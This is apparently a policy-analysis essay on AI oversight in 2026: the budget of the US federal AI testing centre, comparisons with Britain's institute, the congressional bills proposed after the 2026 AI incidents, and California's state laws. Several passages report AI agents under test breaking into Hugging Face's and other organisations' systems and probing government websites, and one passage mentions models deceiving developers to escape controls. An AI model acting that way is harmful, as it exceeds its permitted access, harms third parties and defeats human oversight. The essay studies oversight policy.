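The administration's surprisingly large request would raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* by two NIST officials, Gates and Szakal (2026). Their $11 million baseline is higher than the appropriators' $10 million. The same request would cut NIST's total budget, excluding local projects chosen by legislators, by 28 per cent, from $1,184 million to $854 million, and would end a $175 million programme that helps American manufacturers.

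NIST would use the $17 million increase partly for oversight, by testing commercial AI systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and partly to analyse Chinese models and speed up the "global adoption of American AI". The administration that stopped the centre from publishing also wants to more than double its budget. These positions are compatible, because a president can want skilled testers and still prefer that they report to him privately.

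In fiscal 2026, NIST's budget included $663 million for local projects that members of Congress had requested, such as buildings and equipment for institutions outside NIST. That is about 60 times the centre's budget. This fits Mayhew's account of credit claiming.

House appropriators proposed cutting NIST's total budget by 30 per cent for 2027, but the cut would be less severe for the centre because about seven-tenths of it would come from these local projects. The laboratory programme, which includes the centre, would lose 14 per cent.

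The Senate's version came out in November. The summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at several science agencies, including NIST, to make the country more competitive. It lists AI alongside quantum information science and weather research but does not mention testing developers' models. Anything the committee proposes for the centre remains a proposal until the House and Senate agree on a bill.

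The Senate Appropriations Committee's shorter summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, highlights $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls within the Commerce Department. That is 41 times the centre's current appropriation. The bureau handles many kinds of exports, so it needs far more people than a testing centre. Still, the comparison shows that Congress is willing to fund a large technical agency in the same department when its job is to keep technology away from rivals.

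### What the authorising bill would buy

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version before the committee in June, would leave most of the centre's work unchanged. Testing would remain voluntary, and the director would have no authority to make or enforce rules.

The bill would help with hiring by letting the Commerce Secretary pay scientists and engineers up to the vice president's salary, without following the usual federal pay rules. But the Secretary could appoint only 15 people this way, the cap Representative Obernolte tried to remove.

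It would not require the centre to resume publishing. The director "may" release an evaluation if he considers this appropriate, but may not release information from a company without its consent. No federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the related activity. These limits give developers a reason to share information with the centre, but they also mean that the centre could learn of a serious problem and be unable to give a regulator evidence to use against the company.

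The bill authorises money through fiscal 2032, but the section would expire five years after becoming law. If the president signed it in December 2026, the centre would lose its legal mandate in December 2031, less than three months into fiscal 2032.

The $100 million figure comes from a different text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft that Obernolte and Representative Trahan released in June. The draft would authorise $100 million for each of fiscal 2027, 2028 and 2029, so the figure is correct, but it would also give the centre more duties. The centre would receive incident reports from developers, and license and supervise the private auditors who checked them.

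Unlike the committee's bill, the draft also gave the centre a second source of money. The director could charge fees to the auditors and to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and could spend the fees without waiting for an appropriation. This would have protected the centre if Congress appropriated too little, although the centre's mandate under the draft would have lasted only three years.

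The draft would authorise five times as much per year as the committee's bill, but only two and a half times as much in total ($300 million against $120 million). Headlines that report only totals could therefore easily mislead readers about the two texts.

Few people have argued publicly that the centre's $10 million appropriation is enough. At the June committee meeting, the Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported authorising more than $20 million, according to Roll Call. The senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for $100 million, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the centre could use more resources. Raising the appropriation to $100 million would take about 0.1 per cent of the $81 billion in the Senate's bill.

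However, none of these supporters writes the spending bills. Appropriators have a fixed total for each bill, and the one that funds the centre also pays for the FBI, federal prisons, space exploration and the 2030 census. Each of those has its own supporters, many with jobs at stake. The centre's budget is therefore probably small mainly because nobody who controls the money has made it a priority, and less because of outright opposition.

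### A developer that asks for a better-funded tester

In June 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went to Washington to ask Congress to spend more on AI testing at the Commerce Department, and to argue against making developers get government approval before they release a model. NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Opposes US Approval For AI Model Releases* and Stanciuc's (2026) *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* report both requests. OpenAI wanted the department to add scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security.

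OpenAI's request for this money suggests that developers do not oppose all oversight, and the difference between an oversight body's capacity and its powers helps explain why. A well-staffed centre that can't block a model costs OpenAI little, since taxpayers pay for it, and its tests may reassure customers. A requirement for approval could delay a release and reduce profits, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Officials who fund voluntary testing can also say they have acted, which may weaken the case for compulsory approval.

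OpenAI may also have sincerely wanted better tests. In September it went further and endorsed a measure that would require independent audits of AI models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. That endorsement is harder to explain as a way of avoiding obligations, though a company may accept audits to avoid something stricter. OpenAI's position on the fees in the discussion draft would reveal more about its motives, because the fees would make it pay for the testers itself.

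The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cohere among those that endorsed an earlier bill to put the centre into law. That bill passed the committee in September 2024 but never became law. So the developers' support was not enough to get the centre a statute, and their hostility can't be the main reason it lacks one. But an endorsement takes a company almost no effort, and their lobbyists may have spent most of their time on other bills.

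### Why Britain spends about eight times as much

The Associated Press reports that the British centre's budget is about eight times its American counterpart's, while Transformer says it is almost six times as large. Both are about right. At $1.33 to the pound, Britain's planned £60 million for 2026/27 is $80 million, or eight times the American appropriation. The £66 million planned for 2025/26 was $88 million, or almost six times the American centre's $15 million, including its loan. If Congress granted the administration's request for $28 million, Britain would still spend nearly three times as much.

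There are four common explanations for the difference.

There is good evidence that the prime minister's sponsorship helped the UK's AI Safety Institute get its initial funding. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, whose chair reported to Sunak. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. The American institute started at almost the same time without comparable funding. But Sunak lost office in 2024, and the Labour government that replaced his kept the institute, renamed it and planned its funding to 2029/30. A prime minister's interest may matter most in getting a body its first large budget, after which its own staff, achievements and allies can help sustain it.

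Budget procedure also makes Britain's AI Security Institute easier to fund. A minister whose government has a secure majority doesn't need a separate vote in Parliament to fund it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) divides its own budget among programmes each year, and its ministers can move unspent money during the year. DSIT has also planned the institute's budget four years ahead, whereas the institute's American counterpart often doesn't know its budget until months into the year.

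The procedure makes it easier for ministers to fund the institute generously, but it does not explain why they wanted to. They could have used it to give the institute only £10 million, and they could use it to cut the institute's funding without a public fight. The American loan also shows that officials in Washington can sometimes find money without a new appropriation.

A third explanation is that Britain saw a diplomatic opportunity. It has few leading developers of its own, so testing other countries' models gives it influence it would otherwise lack. Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023, and DSIT's accounts for 2025–26 call the institute the world's leading government capability of its kind. British officials clearly value this reputation, but it is less certain that they fund the institute because of it. Canada and Singapore could have sought the same role,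 but they announced much smaller sums.

The weakest explanation for Britain's higher spending is that few AI developers are British, so the government risks little by annoying them. If that were right, American developers would have kept their own country's centre small, but several of the largest asked Congress to strengthen it. Canada and Singapore also have few developers, and they spend less than Britain. The explanation might work better for legal powers, which developers have more reason to resist, but Britain has not given its institute regulatory powers.

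The evidence is strongest for two explanations, that the prime minister wanted the institute and that a procedure let him pay for it quickly. With so few countries to compare, it is impossible to say how much each contributed. It would help to see whether other governments where the executive controls the budget increase their spending after a new leader takes up AI safety.

Britain plans to cut the institute's budget from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, a total of £240 million over the four years. DSIT describes this as enough to "maintain current operations". If prices rose by 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27.

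Over the same years, the planned budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious scientific projects, rises from £220 million to £400 million. The government has also backed a Sovereign AI Unit, which supports the domestic industry, with up to £500 million, about twice the institute's four-year budget. British ministers have put more into AI oversight than American legislators have, but they too spend more on promoting AI than on overseeing it.

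### What a comparison with developers' spending shows

Developers spend far more than the bodies that test their models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. The American centre's appropriation is about one seven-hundredth of that, and the British institute's budget is about one ninetieth. Both comparisons understate the gap, because there are several developers and they have grown since 2024.

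Even a very good oversight body might need only a small fraction of what developers spend, because it can test models without training them. These ratios therefore don't show that the budgets are too small. They are better evidence about pay, since oversight bodies and developers compete for the same experts.

Political spending is a more useful comparison for understanding political incentives. In 2025, Meta spent 2.6 times the centre's yearly appropriation on lobbying about AI and other issues. By the highest counts, the two networks of AI super PACs spent more than eleven times that appropriation on the midterms, though over half of that money came from the side that wants stricter rules. Legislators therefore hear far less from people paid to test AI models than from those paid to influence AI policy.

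The cost of a good test is a more useful guide to whether a budget is adequate. Britain's institute has warned that tests run with little computing power can understate what a model can do, and that the most informative ones "may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because an AI system that fails at a cyberattack on its first few attempts may succeed if it can keep trying.

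When an oversight body's budget grows, its computing budget per test can grow faster, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a centre employs 25 people at $250,000 each, or $6.25 million in all. A $10 million budget leaves $3.75 million for computing, or $250,000 for each model if it tests 15 a year. With $28 million and 50 employees, it would have $15.5 million left, or just over $1 million for each model. A budget 2.8 times as large would let it double its staff and spend about four times as much on computing for each test.

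If each model needed $1 million of computing, the smaller centre could afford to test only three of the 15 properly. It could instead run cheaper tests on all 15 and risk missing dangerous capabilities, or ask developers to provide the computing free. The last option would save public money, but a developer unhappy with the results could then make the next test harder to run.

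## Congress and the White House before and after the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites. The incidents did far less harm than thalidomide or the Deepwater Horizon spill, but officials could no longer call the danger hypothetical.

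The incidents allow a rough comparison of federal officials' willingness to fund and empower AI oversight before and after them. The comparison is rough because industry leaders also issued grim warnings in September, and Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. If officials had started granting new powers, it would be hard to know which of these events had persuaded them. But all three pushed toward more oversight, so a lack of new funding or powers is easier to interpret.

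### Before July, officials mostly fought over the states

The main federal dispute was over whether to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A second attempt to attach preemption to an unrelated bill also failed. In March 2026 the White House and House Republican leaders tried again with a package on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

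President Trump had meanwhile tried to bypass Congress. His executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a legal team solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose laws the administration considered too burdensome would lose access to some federal broadband money. Governors of both parties objected (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor a federal agency has the authority to override state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). If the center is right, the administration needs Congress to pass a statute, which gives Democrats bargaining power.

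Before the incidents, the White House was willing to confront even its own party to oppose AI regulation. In February 2026 it wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

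The White House took a voluntary approach to testing. An executive order of 2 June directed agencies to draw up a framework under which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reported that the order explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing or approval.

Two days later Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, which offered binding federal rules in return for preempting some state laws. Large developers would have had to publish safety plans and admit licensed auditors every six months, or pay up to $1 million per violation per day. States would have lost the power to regulate how companies build AI systems, but not how people use them. The federal rules and the preemption would both have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle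 Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

The House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it too. Later in June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

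Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already proposed compulsory testing of the most powerful models by the Energy Department before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A bill for compulsory testing introduced after July is therefore weak evidence that the incidents changed anyone's mind.

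### What officials did after July

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, responded to the Hugging Face news with a bill requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* describes other lawmakers pushing for mandatory incident reports and testing. Kelley's (2026) *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* reports that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee to amend and vote on a safety bill in September, with new language on containing AI systems. By mid-September the bill's main sponsor was hoping for a hearing in November instead.

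The leaders of the House disagreed about whether Congress should act. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, called on developers to regulate themselves, saying, "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down." Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, wanted "decisive congressional action immediately". Most members left Washington that week until after the election, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

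The responses that officials completed by December mostly took time and publicity from them, but little else.

| Response | What it took from officials | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Senate inquiry into OpenAI (September) | Staff time | Documents and testimony, if senators issue subpoenas |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry (confirmed 30 September) | Staff time, and perhaps a court fight | Documents, under existing law |
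| White House accord (29 September) | A signing ceremony | Nothing |
| Super Intelligence Force (October) | A senior official's time | Nothing new without a statute |
| House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus (November) | Members' time | Nothing |

The White House accord came closest to oversight. Trump and the heads of six technology companies agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, like the June testing framework, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump then put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. A future president could drop the accord and the force without asking Congress.

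The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is potentially the most serious of the five, because the commission can demand records and sue. But Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the incidents can't have caused it. The House caucus has more than two dozen members from both parties. It plans to assess future AI failures with help from members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies, according to Lau and colleagues, but developers can refuse to help.

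Democrats have promised many more investigations once they control the committees in January. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks these promises, which cover AI companies, data centres, surveillance, chip exports and much else. Subpoenas can reveal facts that a company would rather keep private. Hearings can also lead to legislation, as when Kefauver's hearings on drugs prepared the bill that Congress passed after thalidomide. But when an investigation ends, its staff move on to the next subject.

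Some senators proposed a 2027 homeland security bill that would give the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect computer networks, about $77 million more than in 2026. They also want more than $60 million spent on hiring for critical positions, which is six times CAISI's appropriation. The agency would help hospitals, power grids and local governments defend themselves, but it would not inspect the developers whose agents might attack them. Senators can fund defence without confronting developers, and the spending may even create customers for AI security products.

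### What the FRONTIER Act would let officials do

The most detailed proposal for new powers is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. They had split their June draft into eleven bills, and this one contains the safety provisions. Most of the work came before the Hugging Face news, so the timing looks mainly coincidental.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the bill's three tiers of duties. A developer in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the lower tiers. An operation here is one step of arithmetic, and the money thresholds cover the previous three years.

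| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, and report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
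| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Retain a licensed private verifier with access to unredacted records at any time |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive the reports and license the verifiers. The Attorney General and state attorneys general who opted in could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A company with yearly revenue of $36.5 billion takes in $100 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation would be 1 per cent of its daily revenue. It might pay the penalty if obeying meant delaying a profitable model.

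Under the bill, only the Commerce Secretary could stop a model, and only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could bring a penalty of $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. A private verifier who saw an imminent danger would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

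Under these rules, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, since loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because the Secretary would have needed to show that the model presented a danger on a much larger scale, and the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not count falls in share value as property damage.

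The emergency power would also restrain the administration, because federal officials could use no other power to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's models in 2026, and the bill seems to rule out doing so again. A developer that fears sudden orders from the White House might prefer a power subject to deadlines and a judge's review.

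Several weaknesses would limit what the new office could do. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, so if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law. The office would also need staff quickly, because three sets of rules would be due within 180 days. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* lists many more tasks, including reviewing incident reports, licensing verifiers and collecting fees. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and a Secretary who disliked the law could choose someone who would be slow to enforce it.

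### Reviews by the NSA and a board without penalties

The American AI Security Act would give more of the work to the government. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency access to it, along with information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release.

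If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, much as drug companies could before 1962. Developers would therefore gain little if the government hired more reviewers, and a future administration could weaken the law by leaving reviewers' posts empty.

The NSA would review a model before its release, but the agents in July were still being tested, so they could have broken into Hugging Face before the agency saw the model. The FRONTIER Act applies earlier, because its reporting duties and emergency orders cover models that a company uses only internally.

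On 18 November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, proposed a much milder bill. The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board inside CISA to investigate major cyber and AI incidents and recommend improvements. The board would have no regulatory or enforcement authority, and its reviews would not assign legal liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

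The board's lack of penalties is defensible, because people may speak more openly to an investigator who can't punish them. American plane crash investigators can't fine airlines either. A bill creating such a board is also easier to pass, since the board threatens no company and takes no authority from another regulator. Its value would depend on whether it could obtain evidence from an unwilling developer, and on whether a regulator with the power to act read its findings. As of December, the second condition would be hard to meet, because no statute had given any federal body powers over frontier models.

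None of these bills had become law at the start of December 2026, and public accounts mention no committee vote on any of them.

| Bill | Most it would let officials do | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Suspend a model for up to 90 days at a time | With two House committees, while Trahan rewrites it |
| American AI Security Act | Make release depend on a government review | With two House committees |
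| ROOT CAUSE Act | Investigate and recommend | Introduced on 18 November |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu) | Order a shutdown after certain catastrophes | Lieu still plans to push it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause advanced development until a new agency exists | Introduced in both chambers in September |

All of them will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. The FRONTIER Act gained only a little support in the 435-member House. It had five original co-sponsors in July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and 11 by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

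### Why safety groups turned down a deal

Some of the strongest opposition to the June draft came from people who want stricter oversight. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to the super PAC network Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked preemption and hardly mentioned the safety rules she was offering. Leicht criticises this campaign in *The Flood*, though he admits that he liked the draft.

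Leicht thinks the groups opposed the deal for two reasons. First, they expected public concern and new state laws to bring them a better offer later, so they wanted to defeat a weak deal early. Second, a safety group that took the deal could have lost the labour unions, child safety groups and populists who had helped stop earlier attempts at preemption. Most of these allies would never trade state laws for narrow rules on catastrophic risk.

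Some critics also objected to the safety rules themselves. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". A group with that view had less reason to accept preemption of state laws in exchange for federal safety rules.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety group values the draft at 60 points, after subtracting the state laws it would lose, and values its prospects without the draft at 50. If the draft has a 20 per cent chance of passing with the group's support, the expected result is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 50, or 52 points. If the group's opposition cuts that chance to 5 per cent, the expected result is 50.5. Opposing the draft lowers the expected result by only 1.5 points, because the draft would probably have failed anyway.

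Leicht agrees that the draft was unlikely to pass, but worries more about the effect on other legislators. Members who want to try an unusual compromise on AI safety have now seen safety advocates run ads against a colleague who did. In the example, a campaign that scared off a few future sponsors, lowering the value of waiting from 50 to 48, would do more damage than losing the draft.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they protect people more than the federal law does. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. By waiting, safety groups got a proposal closer to what they want, but it has less to attract the Republicans whose votes it may need.

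The industry would lose most if Congress chose a federal floor, which states could exceed, over full preemption. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, claims that full preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That figure depends on the association's own assumptions. Even a much smaller benefit would give companies a reason to accept audits in exchange for preemption, but a federal floor would remove most of that reason.

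### Committees guard their territory

Several members have tried to bring AI policy under one committee, and existing committees have resisted under both parties. In February 2025, Obernolte was pushing for a select committee on AI. He said existing committees worried that "we want to steal their jurisdiction away", according to Axios' *What we're hearing* (2025). Incoming Democratic committee leaders lobbied against the same idea in November 2026. Neither the incidents nor the election seems to have changed this objection.

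Committee chairs value jurisdiction because it brings them hearings, press coverage and influence over companies that donate to campaigns. When Jeffries set up the House Democrats' AI commission in December 2025, he made the senior Democrats on the Science and the Energy and Commerce committees ex officio co-chairs (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission*, 2025). That probably reassured them, since a party commission can't take bills away from a committee. In November 2026 it was still unclear whether he would create a special committee (The Straits Times, *US House Democratic leader says lawmakers need answers on Nvidia*).

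The present committee arrangement slows bills down. As a single bill, the June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the Science Committee approved over the summer the bills it had received, but that none had reached the floor by mid-September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act with Energy and Commerce first and Science second.

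The rival bills would also give power to different agencies, whether Commerce, the NSA, Homeland Security or Energy, and each choice suits different committees. A select panel could compare these options, but it might not have the power to send a bill to the floor. The chairs can also reasonably argue that their own staff know the agencies better. If Democratic leaders want a law more than another round of hearings, they may do better to let one existing committee lead and set a deadline for the others.

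### A law before January or a stronger bill after it

Republicans had more reason than Democrats to pass something in 2026 because they still controlled both chambers and could have included preemption on terms they liked. In September Obernolte, who called Congress "a frustratingly slow process", hoped to combine the pieces of his package into one bill for a floor vote in December. But the plan depended on party leaders, and the Speaker preferred to leave the matter to the companies. The party was also divided on whether to regulate.

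Democrats expected to win at least one chamber and were willing to wait to legislate. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, thought Congress could move quickly on disclosure and outside audits because both developers and safety advocates supported them. A Democrat who agreed with him could still prefer to vote in 2027, when she expected her party to write the bill and get the credit.

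Waiting has left Democrats with a different problem, because Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI and could veto their bills. Based on the seats decided by 1 December, they will have at least 259 votes in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives, if everyone voted.

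Democrats could accept some preemption in return for the president's signature, attach weaker rules to a bill he needs, or pass a strong bill and let him veto it. The last option would please voters and carry little political risk, because nobody would have to run the new office or answer for its mistakes. The vetoed bill might still be useful if it were ready for the next president. Signs of a serious attempt, rather than position taking, would include Democrats seeking Republican votes and putting money for testers into spending bills that Trump can't easily veto.

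Outside groups are making a compromise harder. After the election, more than 50 of them asked Democratic leaders to give committee chairmanships only to members who reject preemption and refuse money from technology super PACs (Bolden, *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*). A chair who agreed would depend less on the industry but would have almost nothing to offer the White House.

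*Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that one of Jeffries's staff built an AI program that drafted political advice. In September, the program recommended "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill". Jeffries's office said he did not know about the program and never used its material. The advice is therefore not evidence of his intentions, although it roughly matches the strategy that Mayhew's theory implies.

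### Is five months too short to judge?

Congress often takes longer than this to pass a law. About eight months passed between the deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law, even though a bill had been before Congress for years. Members were also away for much of the time after July, for the summer break and then the campaign. The lack of a statute therefore does not show that the incidents had no effect.

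Congress acted faster in other cases, passing its drug law three months after the news about thalidomide and its audit law about five weeks after WorldCom's admission. Both times, members had a nearly finished bill and visible victims, whereas in July 2026 the victim was a technology company and many groups had already rejected the draft.

The objection is weaker for the administration, which could act without Congress. Within a month of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the Interior Secretary ordered the break-up of his department's offshore drilling regulator. Trump's officials could have let CAISSI publish its tests again, lent it more staff, or made government contracts depend on independent testing. Five months is long enough to treat their choice of a voluntary accord over these measures as deliberate.

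Washington also moved quickly on chips that autumn. On 29 October the press reported that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI developers use. Within four weeks the Commerce Department had tightened a rule on chips and restricted exports to seven Asian companies. Johnson and Jeffries both backed adding chip limits to the annual defence bill. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that partly dealt with data centres' effect on electricity costs.

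Neither comparison is exact. The chip limits could be attached to a defence bill, an agency was ready to enforce them, and supporters could cite a foreign rival to justify them. They were also not yet law. But Johnson's support for them suggests that he objects to rules that might slow American developers down, rather than to all binding rules on AI companies.

If Congress takes as long over AI as it did over the elixir, it would pass a law around March 2027. It took longer to create the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, through the Dodd–Frank Act, 22 months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. At that pace, Congress would pass an AI law in May 2028, in the middle of the next presidential campaign.

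## Laws in US states, the European Union, Britain and Australia

By December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois each had one. The same few companies sell their models in those states, in Europe and in Australia, so differences among these governments' laws probably result more from officials' circumstances than from the technology.

### California after the veto

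In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, got SB 1047 through the California legislature. It would have made developers of the most expensive models test for catastrophic harms, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. An early version would also have created a fee-funded state office to supervise these developers. Legislators removed the office in the Assembly's appropriations committee. Anthropic had asked for that change, and afterwards said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost even if nobody used them for anything risky.

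Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), it also protects whistleblowers, directs reports of critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and lets the Attorney General seek penalties. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI and Meta lobbied over its terms.

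An earlier version of the bill would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and send the results to the Attorney General, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Legislators dropped this requirement before the bill passed.

SB 53 needs few state employees. It would cost the state Department of Justice low millions of dollars a year, according to an analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53*. Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI oversight programme by February 2026, according to The Criterion AI (2026), citing a Reuters interview. He was also investigating xAI over sexual images that its chatbot, Grok, had made of people without their consent. Unlike most cases that would arise under SB 53, that case had identifiable victims.

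The same month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The group's founder told Fortune (2026) that the law basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan it chooses and be honest about it. The Attorney General's office replied that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. No resulting penalty is publicly known.

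SB 53's reporting requirement covers only events that meet its definition of a critical safety incident, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July may not have met it. The definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke this and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could dispute whether the break-in met either condition.

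### How a commission became a set of instructions

Newsom signed two more AI bills on 9 September 2026, both about private auditors. The final version of SB 813 has little in common with the bill that State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced.

The May 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have required courts to presume that a developer took reasonable care if a private body had certified its model, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later version replaced this presumption with a state AI safety commission that could charge fees to the private verifiers it approved. The fee power was then removed, according to the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). By July 2026 the bill still had a seven-member commission, which would have written standards for testing AI systems.

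The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't have the expertise to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other use of AI. TechNet, a trade association, complained that developers would face a different set of best practices in each state. The Assembly committee responsible for costs approved an amended bill on 13 August, and the version that reached Newsom had no commission.

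The signed text of California's SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency, an existing department, to write criteria for approving verifiers by January 2028. It appropriates no money and states that developers do not have to hire a verifier. The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and no senator voted against it.

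Some of these cuts had a reasonable purpose. The Chamber had a point about expertise, and the agency must still convene working groups of engineers and safety experts. But oversight would have been the commission's only job, while the agency must fit it in among many other duties. The commission would also have belonged to a department under Rohit Chopra, a former head of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whom few companies would have wanted as a supervisor. The bill's history doesn't show whether cost, the Chamber's objection or Chopra's role mattered most.

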